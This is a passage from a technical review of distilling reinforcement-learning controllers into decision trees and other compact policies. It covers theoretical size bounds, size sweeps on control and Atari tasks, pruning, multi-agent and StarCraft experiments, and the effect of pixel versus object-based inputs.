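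### Disturbances and tight tolerances

The number of actions can rise sharply when the system has to stay inside a prescribed region despite disturbances. Rungger and Zamani (2017), in *Invariance Feedback Entropy of Uncertain Control Systems*, give an example with one variable:

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t + u_t + w_t,$$

where the disturbance *w* can be anything between −3 and 3, the action lies between −1 and 1, and the state has to stay between −4 and 4. Deviations halve at every step, so the data-rate theorem for stabilisation requires no information at all. Yet no constant action works, because a start at 4 or at −4 can leave the interval in one step. Two actions do work: −1 above zero and +1 below it.

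A width calculation explains this. Let the permitted interval have width *W*, let the disturbance range have width *D*, and let the system multiply deviations by *a*. States that receive the same action must lie in an interval of some width *w*, which the next step stretches to *aw* + *D*. This has to fit into *W*, so *w* is at most (*W* − *D*)/*a*. A controller without memory therefore needs

$$N \ge \frac{aW}{W - D}$$

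actions. In the example this gives 0.5 × 8/2 = 2. For the growing direction of the pendulum, a disturbance range half as wide as the permitted interval raises the minimum from two actions to three, and one that takes up 90% of it raises the minimum to 11.

With *d* variables that each face this problem separately, the bound is the same expression raised to the power *d*. For 17 variables with the pendulum's growth rate and disturbances half as wide as the tolerance, a single tree needs at least 510,000 leaves. A bound on the task can therefore also grow exponentially with dimension, but separate trees can avoid this, as they can when copying several torques. Seventeen trees with three leaves each would not violate the bound. Rungger and Zamani derive general bounds from the determinant and a ratio of volumes. They also show that, for certain systems, memory saves at most one bit per step,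 which is equivalent to halving the number of symbols.

These results don't carry over directly to a running robot. For a nonlinear system, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) treats settling at a point, staying in a set and global stabilisation as fundamentally different problems. The eigenvalues of the linearised system determine the minimum rate for settling at a point, but a running robot doesn't settle at one.

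### Short descriptions without compact policies

Some tasks have a short description but probably no compact controller in any practical language. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proved this for a family of Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard formal model of a control task with random transitions. The state is a list of bits, and the reward depends on one of them. Each bit's next value depends on the action and a fixed number of current bits, so the description stays short even though the number of states grows exponentially with the number of bits.

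Their proof uses a tool from complexity theory called an interactive proof. A verifier with limited computing time and access to random coin flips questions a prover with unlimited computing power, who tries to convince it that a claim is true. To check that the regions of a map need only three colours, for instance, the verifier could pick two neighbours at random and ask for their colours. Every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, has an interactive proof in which the prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim but almost never of a false one.

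Allender and colleagues turn the verifier into the controlled system. The state is the entire contents of the verifier's memory, and the controller plays the prover, choosing its answers one bit at a time. The controller earns a reward if the verifier accepts, so its best expected return equals the best prover's chance of making the verifier accept.

Suppose a small circuit controlled this system well. We could then decide whether a claim is true by repeatedly simulating the conversation with the circuit as the prover and checking whether the verifier is ever convinced. Every problem in PSPACE would therefore have polynomial-size circuits, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The same would follow from a controller that earned only a small share of the best return, because more repetitions compensate for its lower chance of success. So unless PSPACE has polynomial-size circuits,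 there are infinitely many members of the family on which no polynomial-size circuit earns even a polynomially small fraction of the best return.

Trees and neural networks convert into circuits of similar size, so the theorem applies to both. It does not apply to programs with unlimited running time. A program that contains the task's description and searches all possible futures is short and optimal, but it may take exponentially long to choose each action.

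Liberatore proved a related result for exactly optimal policies, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP, does not collapse. Liberatore then studied the question of intrinsic complexity, which is whether an MDP has a policy of a given size and reward. Limiting the size makes it easier to decide whether a good enough policy exists.

Neither theorem can explain why a student falls short of a successful teacher. A trained network with a good return is itself a compact circuit, so the task has a compact controller in the language of circuits. It remains open how large the controller must be in a more restricted language, such as axis-aligned trees.

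### Simple dynamics that need an enormous tree

In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dong, Luo and Ma construct a task in which that size is exponential in the effective horizon *H*, beyond which discounting makes rewards count for less and less. The state is a number *s* between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. At each step, the reward is roughly the first binary digit of *s* after the point. The system then drops that digit and moves the others one place to the left. Action 1 also adds $2^{-H}$ to the new state and slightly reduces the reward.

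Apart from carries, action 1 flips digit *H* of the next state. Every 1 that reaches the front earns a reward, so the best policy is to use action 1 exactly when digit *H* + 1 of the current state is 0. For example, if *H* = 4 and *s* = 0.10110, the fifth digit is 0, so the policy uses action 1. Shifting gives 0.0110, and action 1 turns this into 0.0111. The new 1 reaches the front three steps later.

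For each action, the dynamics consist of at most three straight lines. But digit *H* + 1 alternates as *s* increases from 0 to 1, which splits the optimal policy into $2^{H+1}$ intervals. A tree that tests *s* against constants needs one leaf per interval, or 2,048 leaves for *H* = 10 and more than 10³⁰ for *H* = 100.

Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy that only has to reach 92% of the optimal return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with *H*. A policy with too few pieces takes the same action throughout most intervals of width $2^{-H}$, although the best action changes halfway through each of them. It also cannot avoid the states where it chooses wrongly, because the shifting digits spread the states almost evenly over the whole range.

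In a language with rounding and remainders, the same optimal policy is one line:

```
action = 1 if floor(2**(H+1) * s) % 2 == 0 else 0
```

A controller that knows the dynamics can also be short if it plans, trying the possible action sequences for the next *k* steps and using a stored value function for the rest. Dong and colleagues show that *k* steps of planning reduce the number of pieces the value function needs by a factor of about $2^k$. Simple enumeration also multiplies the running time by $2^k$, so the controller saves storage by doing more computation. The exponential size results from representing this task's solution as a tree or another piecewise-linear policy, and a long horizon alone was enough to produce it.

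Because an artificial example might be unrepresentative, Dong and colleagues also generated random dynamics with at most four linear pieces and a horizon of 10. Of 1,000 fully random systems, 8.6% had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. With a generator they designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% of systems had an optimal policy with more than 1,000 pieces.

On one of these systems, whose optimal policy has 765 pieces, a Q-network with 16,384 hidden units failed to come close to the best return after a million episodes. Adding three steps of planning was enough to get there. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to representation, but there are other possible explanations. A network that wide can have over 16,000 linear pieces, enough for the 765-piece policy. The optimal Q-function it was trained to estimate has about 40,000, so the failure may come from the choice of training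 target or from the training itself.

Dong and colleagues found little sign of this problem in realistic tasks with simulated humanoids, a robot hand that turns a cube and several robot arms. With enough training data, ordinary networks reached the best known performance on all these tasks, and planning made learning faster without improving the final result. These results only cover large networks, so a tree could still need a huge number of leaves on the same tasks.

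### Linear policies on the locomotion benchmarks

The simulated robots that are hard to control with trees can be controlled by very short linear policies, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the state variables. Rajeswaran and colleagues in 2017 and Mania and colleagues in 2018 trained such policies, which did well on the standard locomotion benchmarks. For half-cheetah, a linear policy has 102 weights (17 for each of the six torques), or 108 numbers with a constant offset for each torque. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree has 4,879 constant leaves. If each leaf stores six torques, the tree holds about 29,000 numbers, not counting the thresholds.

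A linear policy is a single leaf in a tree with linear leaves, so the thousands of constant leaves aren't evidence that running is intrinsically complicated. Their number isn't a lower bound on the size of constant-leaf trees either, because it comes from fitting one teacher with one greedy algorithm, and a smaller tree that produces a different gait may exist.

Distillation may also miss a good linear policy when one exists, because the teacher is usually nonlinear. The best linear fit to its actions may fall over even though a linear policy trained directly on the task would run well. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) note in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* that earlier linear policies for locomotion either relied on carefully designed input features or exploited unrealistic behaviour, such as the rapid leg movements of Mania and colleagues' policies.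 A shorter controller may therefore be enough for a benchmark that rewards speed than for the task its designers had in mind.

Xie and colleagues' own experiments involve more demanding movements. Their simulated humanoid has to imitate recorded motions, including a backflip, table-tennis footwork and parkour. At each control step *t*, its action is

$$a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + \hat a_t,$$

where *s* is the robot's state and $\hat a_t$ holds the joint angles of the recorded motion. A small network computes the matrix $K_t$ and the offset $k_t$ from the recorded pose alone. For a fixed recording, they depend only on time, so at any given moment the response to the robot's state is linear. Xie and colleagues expected this restriction to hurt, but the policies performed about as well as ordinary networks and sometimes better. They also made a physical four-legged robot hop while swinging an arm.

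With time as an input, such a policy is equivalent to a tree that tests only the time and has one linear leaf per control step. At 30 steps per second, a two-second movement takes 60 leaves, each with its own matrix. This tree is far larger than a single linear policy, but the number of leaves grows with the length of the movement, not exponentially with the number of variables. The recording makes the problem easier because it specifies where every joint should be at every moment. A robot that has to choose between movements would also need tests on its state, and these experiments don't show how many.

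## Size sweeps: return and fidelity as trees grow on high-dimensional control

The theory doesn't settle whether a good tree for a task like half-cheetah needs a handful of leaves or impractically many, and only measurements can narrow this down. A size sweep keeps the teacher, the states and the fitting algorithm fixed, varies the permitted number of leaves, and records the return at each size. Full sweeps are rare on hard tasks, and many papers report only one tree per task, often the largest allowed.

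### Tree sizes and returns on fifteen tasks

In the table, the top four rows come from Bastani and colleagues, the next ten from *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, and the Hopper row from Cichocki's thesis. "Discrete" means the controller picks from a list of actions, and "continuous" means it sets the listed number of forces or torques.

| Task | State variables | Actions | Leaves | Student return | Teacher return |
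|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (200 steps) | 4 | 2 discrete | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 5 | 3 discrete | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong, extracted features | 7 | 3 discrete | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 continuous | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| CartPole (500 steps) | 4 | 2 discrete | up to 1,024 | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 3 discrete | up to 340 | −102 | −101 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 1 continuous | up to 1,024 | 94 | 94 |
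| Acrobot | 6 | 3 discrete | up to 1,024 | −86 | −84 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 1 continuous | up to 1,024 | −207 | −174 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 discrete | up to 1,024 | 233 | 149 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 2 continuous | up to 1,024 | 236 | 262 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 continuous | up to 1,024 | 355 | 355 |
| Walker2D | 17 | 6 continuous | up to 1,024 | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 continuous | up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
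| Hopper | 11 | 3 continuous | about 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3,766 |

With up to eight state variables, the students mostly come close to their teachers, and on LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land gently between two flags, the student does far better than its teacher. With 17 variables and a cap of 1,024 leaves, the students get about half of the teacher's return. The Walker2D figure overstates the student's skill, because the task gives 1 point for every step the robot stays up. A robot that just stood for all 1,000 steps would score about 1,000.

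These groups differ in more than the number of variables. Walker2D and HalfCheetah also have six torques instead of one or two, and their returns have no fixed upper limit. A cart-pole controller cannot score above 500 however good its teacher is, but in these two tasks a better teacher always raises the return the student has to match.

A tree with more leaves than a task needs can still fall short of a perfect score. Four leaves are enough to balance the pole in CartPole, but the student had up to 1,024 and scored 12 points below its teacher. That small loss must come from the fit or the data.

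### Atari Pong

On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER and plain DAgger with the same teacher and extracted features, varied the maximum tree depth from 4 to 16, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each level of return. Return is points won minus points lost, with a maximum of 21.

| Return reached | Leaves with VIPER | Leaves with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (an even game) | 16 | 64 |
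| 20 | 64 | 1,730 |
| 21 (no point lost) | 385 | 3,984 |

On Pong, a 64-leaf DAgger tree only ties its opponent, while a VIPER tree of the same size plays almost perfectly. The two methods differ only in how they weight states, so a sweep with DAgger alone would have overstated how large a Pong controller must be. VIPER's 385 leaves are also only an upper bound on that size.

The required size also depends heavily on the required return. A VIPER tree with a return of 20 loses at most about one point per game, and eliminating that loss takes six times as many leaves. A claim such as "Pong needs 385 leaves" therefore applies only to a particular method and standard of play.

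### Two half-cheetah results that don't compare

Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree earned 96% of its teacher's return with 4,879 leaves, while the tree in the pruning study earned 56% with at most 1,024. Too many other things differed between the two to plot them on one curve or conclude that five times as many leaves nearly close the gap.

The biggest difference is between the teachers. Bastani and colleagues trained theirs with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, and it reached a return of 4,189. The pruning study's teacher was trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, and reached 8,898. The smaller tree earned a higher return than the larger one, 5,023 against 4,014. If running is scored the same way in both versions of the task, a return of 4,014 doesn't require 4,879 leaves, and the larger tree reached 96% of its teacher's return partly because that teacher was easier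 to match.

The training states may matter too. In the pruning study, scikit-learn fitted a tree to a large set of state-action pairs generated by the teacher. As described, this procedure never visits the states that the student reaches through its own mistakes. Kohler and colleagues compared this kind of one-off copying, called behaviour cloning, with DAgger on four simulated robots, including half-cheetah, and DAgger produced better students on average. Better data might therefore recover some of the missing 44% with the same 1,024 leaves.

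The leaf limit, the pruning study's explanation, may still account for much of the shortfall. Cichocki's Hopper trees, all fitted to the same teacher with the same method, earned far higher returns as they grew. But nobody has shown the same for half-cheetah by fitting trees of several sizes to one teacher.

### Pruning a tree and running it again

The rest of the pruning study works in the opposite direction. It starts from the large trees in the table and makes them smaller, measuring the return along the way. Two of its three methods are simple: one cuts off everything below a given depth, and the other turns a branch into a leaf when nearly all the training states in it carry the same action. The third, called Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning, uses the running system:

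1. Run the tree and count how often each node gets a visit.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which changes nothing about the behaviour.
4. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
5. If the return has fallen too far, undo the removal, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

Step 5 is needed because a rarely visited leaf can be vital. The rule for "too far" compares the new tree with the previous one and with a fixed floor, so the return may fall gradually over many steps.

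With all three pruning methods, the return on most tasks declined slowly as leaves were removed, then dropped sharply. The method that measures the return did best on most tasks, and it pruned the cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. On Acrobot, where the controller has to swing up a two-link arm, the return temporarily rose above its starting value during pruning.

LunarLanderContinuous has a stranger curve. These are some of the steps, with the spread of the returns after the ± sign:

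| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves lands the spacecraft better than the one with 116. Some of this difference could be noise, since returns vary enormously between episodes. The difference would be 3.6 standard errors with 100 episodes per tree, but little more than one with 10. Results from trees of similar sizes make it less likely that noise is the whole explanation. Five trees with 116 to 126 leaves average a return of 148, while five with 29 to 33 leaves average 187.

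If the dip is real, the number of leaves can't explain it. Any tree with 32 leaves can be turned into one with 116 by splitting leaves and giving both halves the same action, so the best tree with 116 leaves is at least as good as the best with 32. A real dip therefore means the procedure picked a worse tree than it could have. A likely reason is that removing one branch while keeping another disrupts a sequence of actions that only worked together, and later cuts remove the rest of that sequence.

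### Forty thousand small students

Kohler and colleagues varied the class of student as well as its size. They took trained teachers from a public collection and copied each with linear rules, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small neural networks, in 15 versions altogether. The trees had at most 256 leaves, and the largest networks had 16 units per layer. They tested the students on eight standard control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games, with the games represented as lists of object properties instead of pixels.

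Returns are scaled so that a random controller scores 0 and the teacher 1, and the middle half of the results is then averaged to limit the effect of outliers. The averages are roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on the standard control problems, but reach only about 0.3 at best on the robots and about 0.2 on the Atari games. They include very small students, such as networks with two units per layer, so they are a poor guide to how well a good tree of 256 leaves would do. The evidence is also weaker for the robots and Atari games, where the losses are largest, because they account for only about 5,000 and 400 of the students, compared with about 35,000 for standard control.

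To compare classes fairly, Kohler and colleagues translated every student into plain Python without loops or array operations. They measured each program's memory use and the time it took to choose an action, then picked the student with the highest return in each class and ran it on 100 fresh episodes. No class gave the best trade-off on every task. On LunarLander a small network did best for its size, and on Pong a tree did. Networks tended to earn the highest returns on standard control tasks, and trees on the Atari games. The Atari games have between 20 and 452 state variables, so this result fits poorly with a simple account in which trees are the weak class and lose more as the state gets larger.

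Some of the simpler students "solved" Pong and HalfCheetah, but the thresholds are modest. HalfCheetah counts as solved at a return of 3,000. Kohler and colleagues and the pruning study both used SAC teachers from the Stable-Baselines3 project, and the pruning study's teacher scored 8,898. If the two teachers are similarly good, a student can solve HalfCheetah with about a third of its teacher's return.

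No student solved Seaquest, an underwater shooting game with 180 state variables and 18 actions. The small networks failed too, so the failure isn't specific to axis-aligned tests. All the students may have been too small, or 100,000 training states may have been too few. The teacher played from pixels, so its actions may also depend on details missing from the object list.

Kohler and colleagues also looked for features of a task that predict how simple its good students are. The number of state variables was by far the most important predictor of the time needed per action, with the length of the teacher's episodes a distant second. Part of this effect is automatic, because a linear rule has one weight per variable for each action and so gets longer with every extra variable, even if the task is no harder. And with only 16 tasks, the number of variables is correlated with many other features,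 such as whether the task is controlling a robot or playing a game.

### Teams of trees

Distilling controllers that work together adds a difficulty that doesn't arise with a single student. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fitted trees to teams of neural controllers in small simulated worlds, with depths of 2, 4 and 6, so at most 4, 16 and 64 leaves. In one world, two defenders have to cover two targets while an adversary tries to find out which one is real.

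The simplest extension of VIPER fits each defender's tree while its partner is still a neural network. MAVIPER fits the trees together instead. It collects states from episodes in which all the defenders run as trees, predicts what each partner's finished tree will do, and drops training examples on which too many of the partners would act wrongly. At 16 leaves and against a neural adversary, the results were:

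| Defenders | Share of episodes in which they covered both targets |
|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 90% |
| Trees fitted together (MAVIPER) | 76% |
| Trees fitted separately (VIPER for each defender) | 32% |
| Trees fitted to the teachers' episodes, without weights | 26% |

All three kinds of tree had the same size limit, so most of the loss with separate fitting comes from the fitting method. The separately fitted trees mostly tested the position of the same target, and the defenders failed to split up. In MAVIPER's trees, each defender concentrated on a different target. The remaining 14 points could come from the size limit or from imperfections in MAVIPER, and this comparison does not separate the two.

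Adding leaves sometimes made up for the weakness of fitting each tree separately. In a chase between two predators and two prey, with one predator replaced by a tree, only MAVIPER came close to the teacher at 4 leaves, but separate fitting did about as well as MAVIPER at 16 and 64 leaves. When trees controlled every agent on the team in a task where three agents had to spread out over three targets, MAVIPER stayed ahead at every size. A test that replaces one agent at a time can therefore badly overestimate how well a team of trees will work.

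The ranking of methods also depends on the score used. Milani and colleagues found that single defenders copied without weights earned the highest reward at depth 6, but that MAVIPER was clearly ahead in how often the team covered both targets. The defenders' reward depends partly on how well the adversary does, so a poor defender can earn a reasonable reward against a poor adversary.

### Fidelity on StarCraft II

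*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) used small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. In the 3m battle, the controller commands three marines against three enemies, and in 8m it commands eight against eight. Each unit can move, stop or attack a particular enemy.

Their method tries to raise fidelity directly. It scores each student by its return minus a penalty for every difference between the student's action probabilities and the teacher's, and keeps a newly fitted student only if it scores higher than the old one. With tree students, this raised fidelity from 72% with DAgger to 89% on 3m, but only from 77% to 79% on 8m.

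They then used the same method with two other kinds of student. A nearest-neighbour student stores its training states and copies the teacher's action from the most similar ones. A support vector machine separates the actions with boundaries that need not follow the axes.

| Student on 8m | Fidelity | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, new method | 79.1% | 24.0% |
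| Nearest neighbour, new method | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, new method | 76.9% | 78.8% |

Fidelity is nearly the same for all five students, while the win rate runs from almost zero to nearly 80%. The corridor example showed that this was possible in principle, and here it happens in a real experiment. The students disagree with the teacher about equally often, but presumably in very different situations. When several enemies are in range, for example, the teacher's choice of target may be hard to predict but make little difference, while a marine that walks away from the fight could lose it. Such hard-to-predict choices might also explain why fidelity stays below 80% for every student.

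Liu and colleagues attribute the low win rates to the limited expressive power of trees. The comparison partly supports this, because the new method did far better with the other two classes on the same task. But they don't report tree sizes, so a tight size limit or a poor fit could have caused the same result. VIPER's near-total failure is a separate problem, because it also uses trees but won far less often than DAgger. Liu and colleagues attribute that gap to VIPER's weighting, which they say discards too many useful but rare states.

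### How a student can beat its teacher

Large losses are not typical, and some students outperform their teachers. Researchers at TH Köln found that shallow trees were sufficient on several tasks and sometimes better than the teacher. In the pruning study, the LunarLander student scored 233, while its teacher scored only 149, below the 200 points needed to solve the task.

A distilled tree can improve on its teacher because each leaf takes the teacher's most common action among the leaf's training states. Suppose the teacher fires the left thruster in 90% of a leaf's states and the right thruster in the other 10%. If those 10% are scattered mistakes, the tree corrects them all, and its return rises even though its fidelity in that leaf is only 90%. If they are exceptions that prevent a crash, the tree omits them and crashes. Leaves in small trees cover larger regions, so small trees remove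 more of the teacher's mistakes but also more of its necessary exceptions.

The pruning study suggests a version of this explanation for LunarLander, that the teacher was overfitted and the simpler student generalised better. Kohler and colleagues suggest something similar for Pong, where only students below a certain complexity solved the game. Neither study tested this. On LunarLanderContinuous, which has the same spacecraft but a better teacher (262), the student did slightly worse. This is consistent with the gain on LunarLander being due mainly to a weak teacher.

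A policy-gradient teacher may also lose points by chance if it samples its actions during the test, because it will occasionally pick a bad one. A tree that always takes the most common action avoids this.

Selection also helps the student, because DAgger and VIPER keep the best of many trees. With 80 rounds, as in Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment, the highest-scoring tree may have been partly lucky. Testing the chosen tree on fresh episodes, as Kohler and colleagues did, removes that luck from the reported score but keeps any real improvement.

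### Reading a plateau

A sweep that flattens out below the teacher's return is weak evidence that trees can't do the task, though that may be the reason. For a linear teacher with 17 equally important variables, the typical error falls as $N^{-1/17}$ as the number of leaves *N* grows, so going from 1,000 leaves to 10,000 reduces the error by only 13%. Over this range, the curve could look flat even though trees would eventually match the teacher. It could also be flat because CART keeps making poor cuts near the root, which extra leaves further down don't repair.

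The data can also produce a plateau, as on MountainCar. The pruning study allowed trees of up to 2,048 leaves there, but none had more than 340, presumably because CART had run out of mixed leaves to split and the tree already reproduced its training set. Raising the limit further had no effect. This did no harm because the student was as good as its teacher. On a harder task, a bad student could plateau in the same way if the training states don't include the situations in which it fails. Large trees also need large samples. Kohler and colleagues' biggest sample of 100,000 states would leave only about 20 states per leaf in a tree the size of Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah controller.

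Measuring fidelity both on the training states and on new states the student reaches by itself would help locate the problem. If fidelity is high on the training states but low on the new ones, the student needs more or better data. If it is low even on the training states, more data won't help, because either no tree of that size can match the teacher well or CART fails to find one that does. Determining which requires a different fitting algorithm that searches for a better tree of the same size.

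## Experiments that change the inputs: pixels against named features

The number of leaves a tree needs depends on the inputs it tests. Most trees in the size sweeps test positions, angles and speeds, which people chose because they matter for the task. A few frames of video contain much the same information, but a tree that tests one pixel at a time can hardly use it.

### What one pixel tells a tree

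In a simple example, the screen is a single row of *m* pixels, all dark except for one bright pixel, the ball. The correct action is "left" if the ball is in the left half and "right" if it is in the right half. A tree that takes the ball's coordinate as input needs one test and two leaves.

A tree that reads pixels can only test whether a particular pixel is bright. A bright pixel shows where the ball is, but a dark one rules out only one position. On the path where every tested pixel is dark, all untested positions end up in the same leaf and get the same action, so the path must test every position in at least one half of the screen. Each of those *m*/2 tests also has a branch for a bright pixel with a leaf of its own, so the tree has at least *m*/2 + 1 leaves.

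For a row of 160 pixels, the tree needs at least 81 leaves instead of two. If the ball can also appear in any of 210 rows, as on an Atari screen, the minimum rises to 16,801. A ball four pixels wide and four high lowers the minimum to roughly a thousand, because the ball then covers each pixel from 16 different positions.

Pixels also make the tree harder to fit. If all *m* positions are equally common, the best cut on the coordinate separates the two actions completely. A cut on a single pixel reduces Gini impurity, the usual measure of how mixed a group is, by only 1/(*m* − 1) as much. Every pixel scores the same, so sampling noise determines which one CART picks. If the ball never appeared at some position during training, testing that pixel would not improve the fit, so the tree may apply the wrong action there.

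However, naming the objects doesn't always help. We can add a paddle that moves along a second row of *m* pixels and make the correct action "left" when the ball is to the left of the paddle and "right" otherwise. A tree that tests the difference between the two positions again needs only two leaves, but a tree that tests the two coordinates separately needs 2*m* − 1. There are *m* states in which the ball is directly above the paddle. If the states at positions 3 and 8 shared a leaf, that leaf would also contain the state with the ball at 3 and the paddle at 8, because no test compares the two positions. That state needs the opposite action, so each of the *m* states needs its own leaf. The same argument gives another *m* − 1 leaves for the states in which the ball is one step to the left of the paddle.

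Here a pixel tree can also manage with 2*m* − 1 leaves, by scanning both rows from the left and stopping at the first bright pixel. With 160 positions, both trees need 319 leaves, while the tree with the difference as an input needs only two.

### Students that read images

VIPER's tree for Atari Pong, the best-known tree distilled from a teacher that takes images as input, uses extracted positions and speeds instead of pixels. Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems. Their result shows that a compact tree can copy an image-based teacher if a separate step extracts these features from the image.

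Neural students can manage without named features. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) distilled Atari teachers into much smaller networks that still played at the teachers' level, and merged the teachers for several games into one network. The screen therefore contains enough information for a small student to play well, and the difficulty lies in getting a tree to use it.

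Soft trees were an early compromise. Each test in a soft tree weighs all the inputs at once, so a single test can compare the total brightness of the two halves of the screen, which is enough for the one-row ball example. Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a soft tree from a network that plays a Mario platform game and inspected the filters in its nodes to see which inputs led to which actions. They described this as a preliminary step. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues later distilled policies into rules instead, in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*. *CDT* (2020), which proposes another kind of tree for reinforcement learning, places soft trees midway between ordinary trees and neural networks. Soft trees are also harder to verify than ordinary trees because their leaves don't correspond to boxes of states.

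### Finding objects by colour

For old video games, a simple program can turn the image into named quantities. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, do it in four steps:

1. Treat the most common colour in the frame as the background.
2. Group neighbouring pixels of the same colour into a "sprite", such as a ball or an alien.
3. Use the sprite's lower left corner as its position.
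4. Subtract its position in the previous frame to get its velocity.

Sieusahai and Guzdial fitted ordinary trees to the actions of teachers that read pixels. They prove that the full set of sprites, with all their pixels, determines the original frame, so translating pixels into sprites loses no information. If a tree does better with sprites than with pixels, the form of the inputs must be responsible. But they didn't fit trees to raw pixels, so the size of any such advantage is unknown.

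The table gives fidelity on new episodes for six of the 13 games. For the right-hand column, the game repeats the previous action with 25% probability at each step, which makes episodes much more varied.

| Game | Fidelity | Fidelity with random repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Breakout | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Pong | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Seaquest | 99.0% | 72.6% |
| Space Invaders | 99.5% | 65.3% |
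| Boxing | 58.0% | 76.2% |

Without random repeats, the new episodes differ from the training episodes only in how long the player waits at the start. The steep drops on Seaquest and Space Invaders suggest that some of the near-perfect scores come from trees that memorised a few very similar episodes.

Boxing violated the method's assumptions because the boxers' moving arms produce many different sprites. Sieusahai and Guzdial also blame the lack of features that describe objects relative to one another, the same problem as with the ball and paddle. In Breakout, the ball and paddle share a colour, so they merge into a new sprite whenever they touch. All these figures measure agreement with the teacher, and the StarCraft results show that a student with similar fidelity can play far worse.

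### Perfect objects and the relations between them

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) gave programs the objects' coordinates directly from the game's memory in eight Atari games, so perception errors can hardly explain a student's poor performance. Trees that tested single coordinates fell far short of their teachers' returns, even with many nodes.

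They then added the difference between every pair of coordinates to the inputs. Some of these differences are distances between objects, and others are speeds, because the coordinates include previous positions. With 64 nodes, or about 32 leaves, the new trees matched or beat their teachers on six of the eight games, but Tennis was still too hard.

This is good evidence that the form of the inputs matters, since the differences contain no information that the coordinates lack. But it applies to small trees. Bastani and colleagues' 385-leaf Pong tree played perfectly without an input for the distance between ball and paddle. Larger trees can partly make up for a missing relation, as the count of 2*m* − 1 leaves would suggest.

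Adding every difference quickly takes a lot of computing resources. The object list for Seaquest has 172 numbers, which form 14,706 pairs. On the games with the longest lists, the fitting program ran out of memory until Kohler and colleagues removed the numbers that never change, which left 54 numbers and 1,431 pairs for Seaquest. They avoid having a human choose the relations, and they criticise some earlier object-based methods for needing carefully designed building blocks.

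### What imperfect extraction costs

A camera-based controller can't look up positions in a game's memory. SCoBots is a framework that separates finding objects, computing their relations and choosing actions. Earlier work on it used perfect object lists throughout. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) replaces those lists with a learned perception module.

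Their module, a neural network, learns to reconstruct each frame from a background and a set of separate objects. It needs no human labels but uses motion between frames to locate objects better. A clustering step sorts the objects into types, a tracker follows them from frame to frame, and fixed formulas compute relations such as distance and speed. A second network learns to play from these relations, and a rule-extraction program distils this network into if-then rules that vote on the action.

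Grandien and colleagues ran both the network and the rules with perfect and with extracted objects, which makes it possible to compare the two losses. These are the returns for the settings in which the complete system did best on each game:

| Controller | Objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | perfect | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Network | extracted | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules | perfect | 15.0 | 91.2 |
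| Rules | extracted | 14.4 | 51.8 |

On Pong, perception lowers the score a little and turning the network into rules lowers it somewhat more, though each score is an average over only five episodes. On Boxing, most of the loss comes from perception. The network loses 28 points when it plays from extracted objects. Turning the network into rules lowers the score by less than two points with perfect objects but by 13 with extracted ones, so the two losses don't simply add up. Grandien and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of input, and the table therefore shows what a controller can learn from imperfect objects. A controller trained on perfect objects might do worse still if it were later attached to a camera.

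The perception module detected objects most accurately on Boxing, even though that was the game where using it lowered the score most. It was slightly less accurate on Pong, where it often missed the ball. Boxing may require more precise judgments of distance than Pong does, but the study didn't test this. On a third game, Skiing, the module mistook many trees for the player, and Grandien and colleagues did not train a controller for that game.

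More relations aren't always better either. On Pong with perfect objects, a shorter list of relations raised the rules' return from 4.8 to 15.0, while the network's improved only from 17.4 to 19.0. On Boxing, the shorter list lowered the rules' return from 91.2 to 67.2, presumably because it left out relations the rules needed.

### Engineered features for a team of drones

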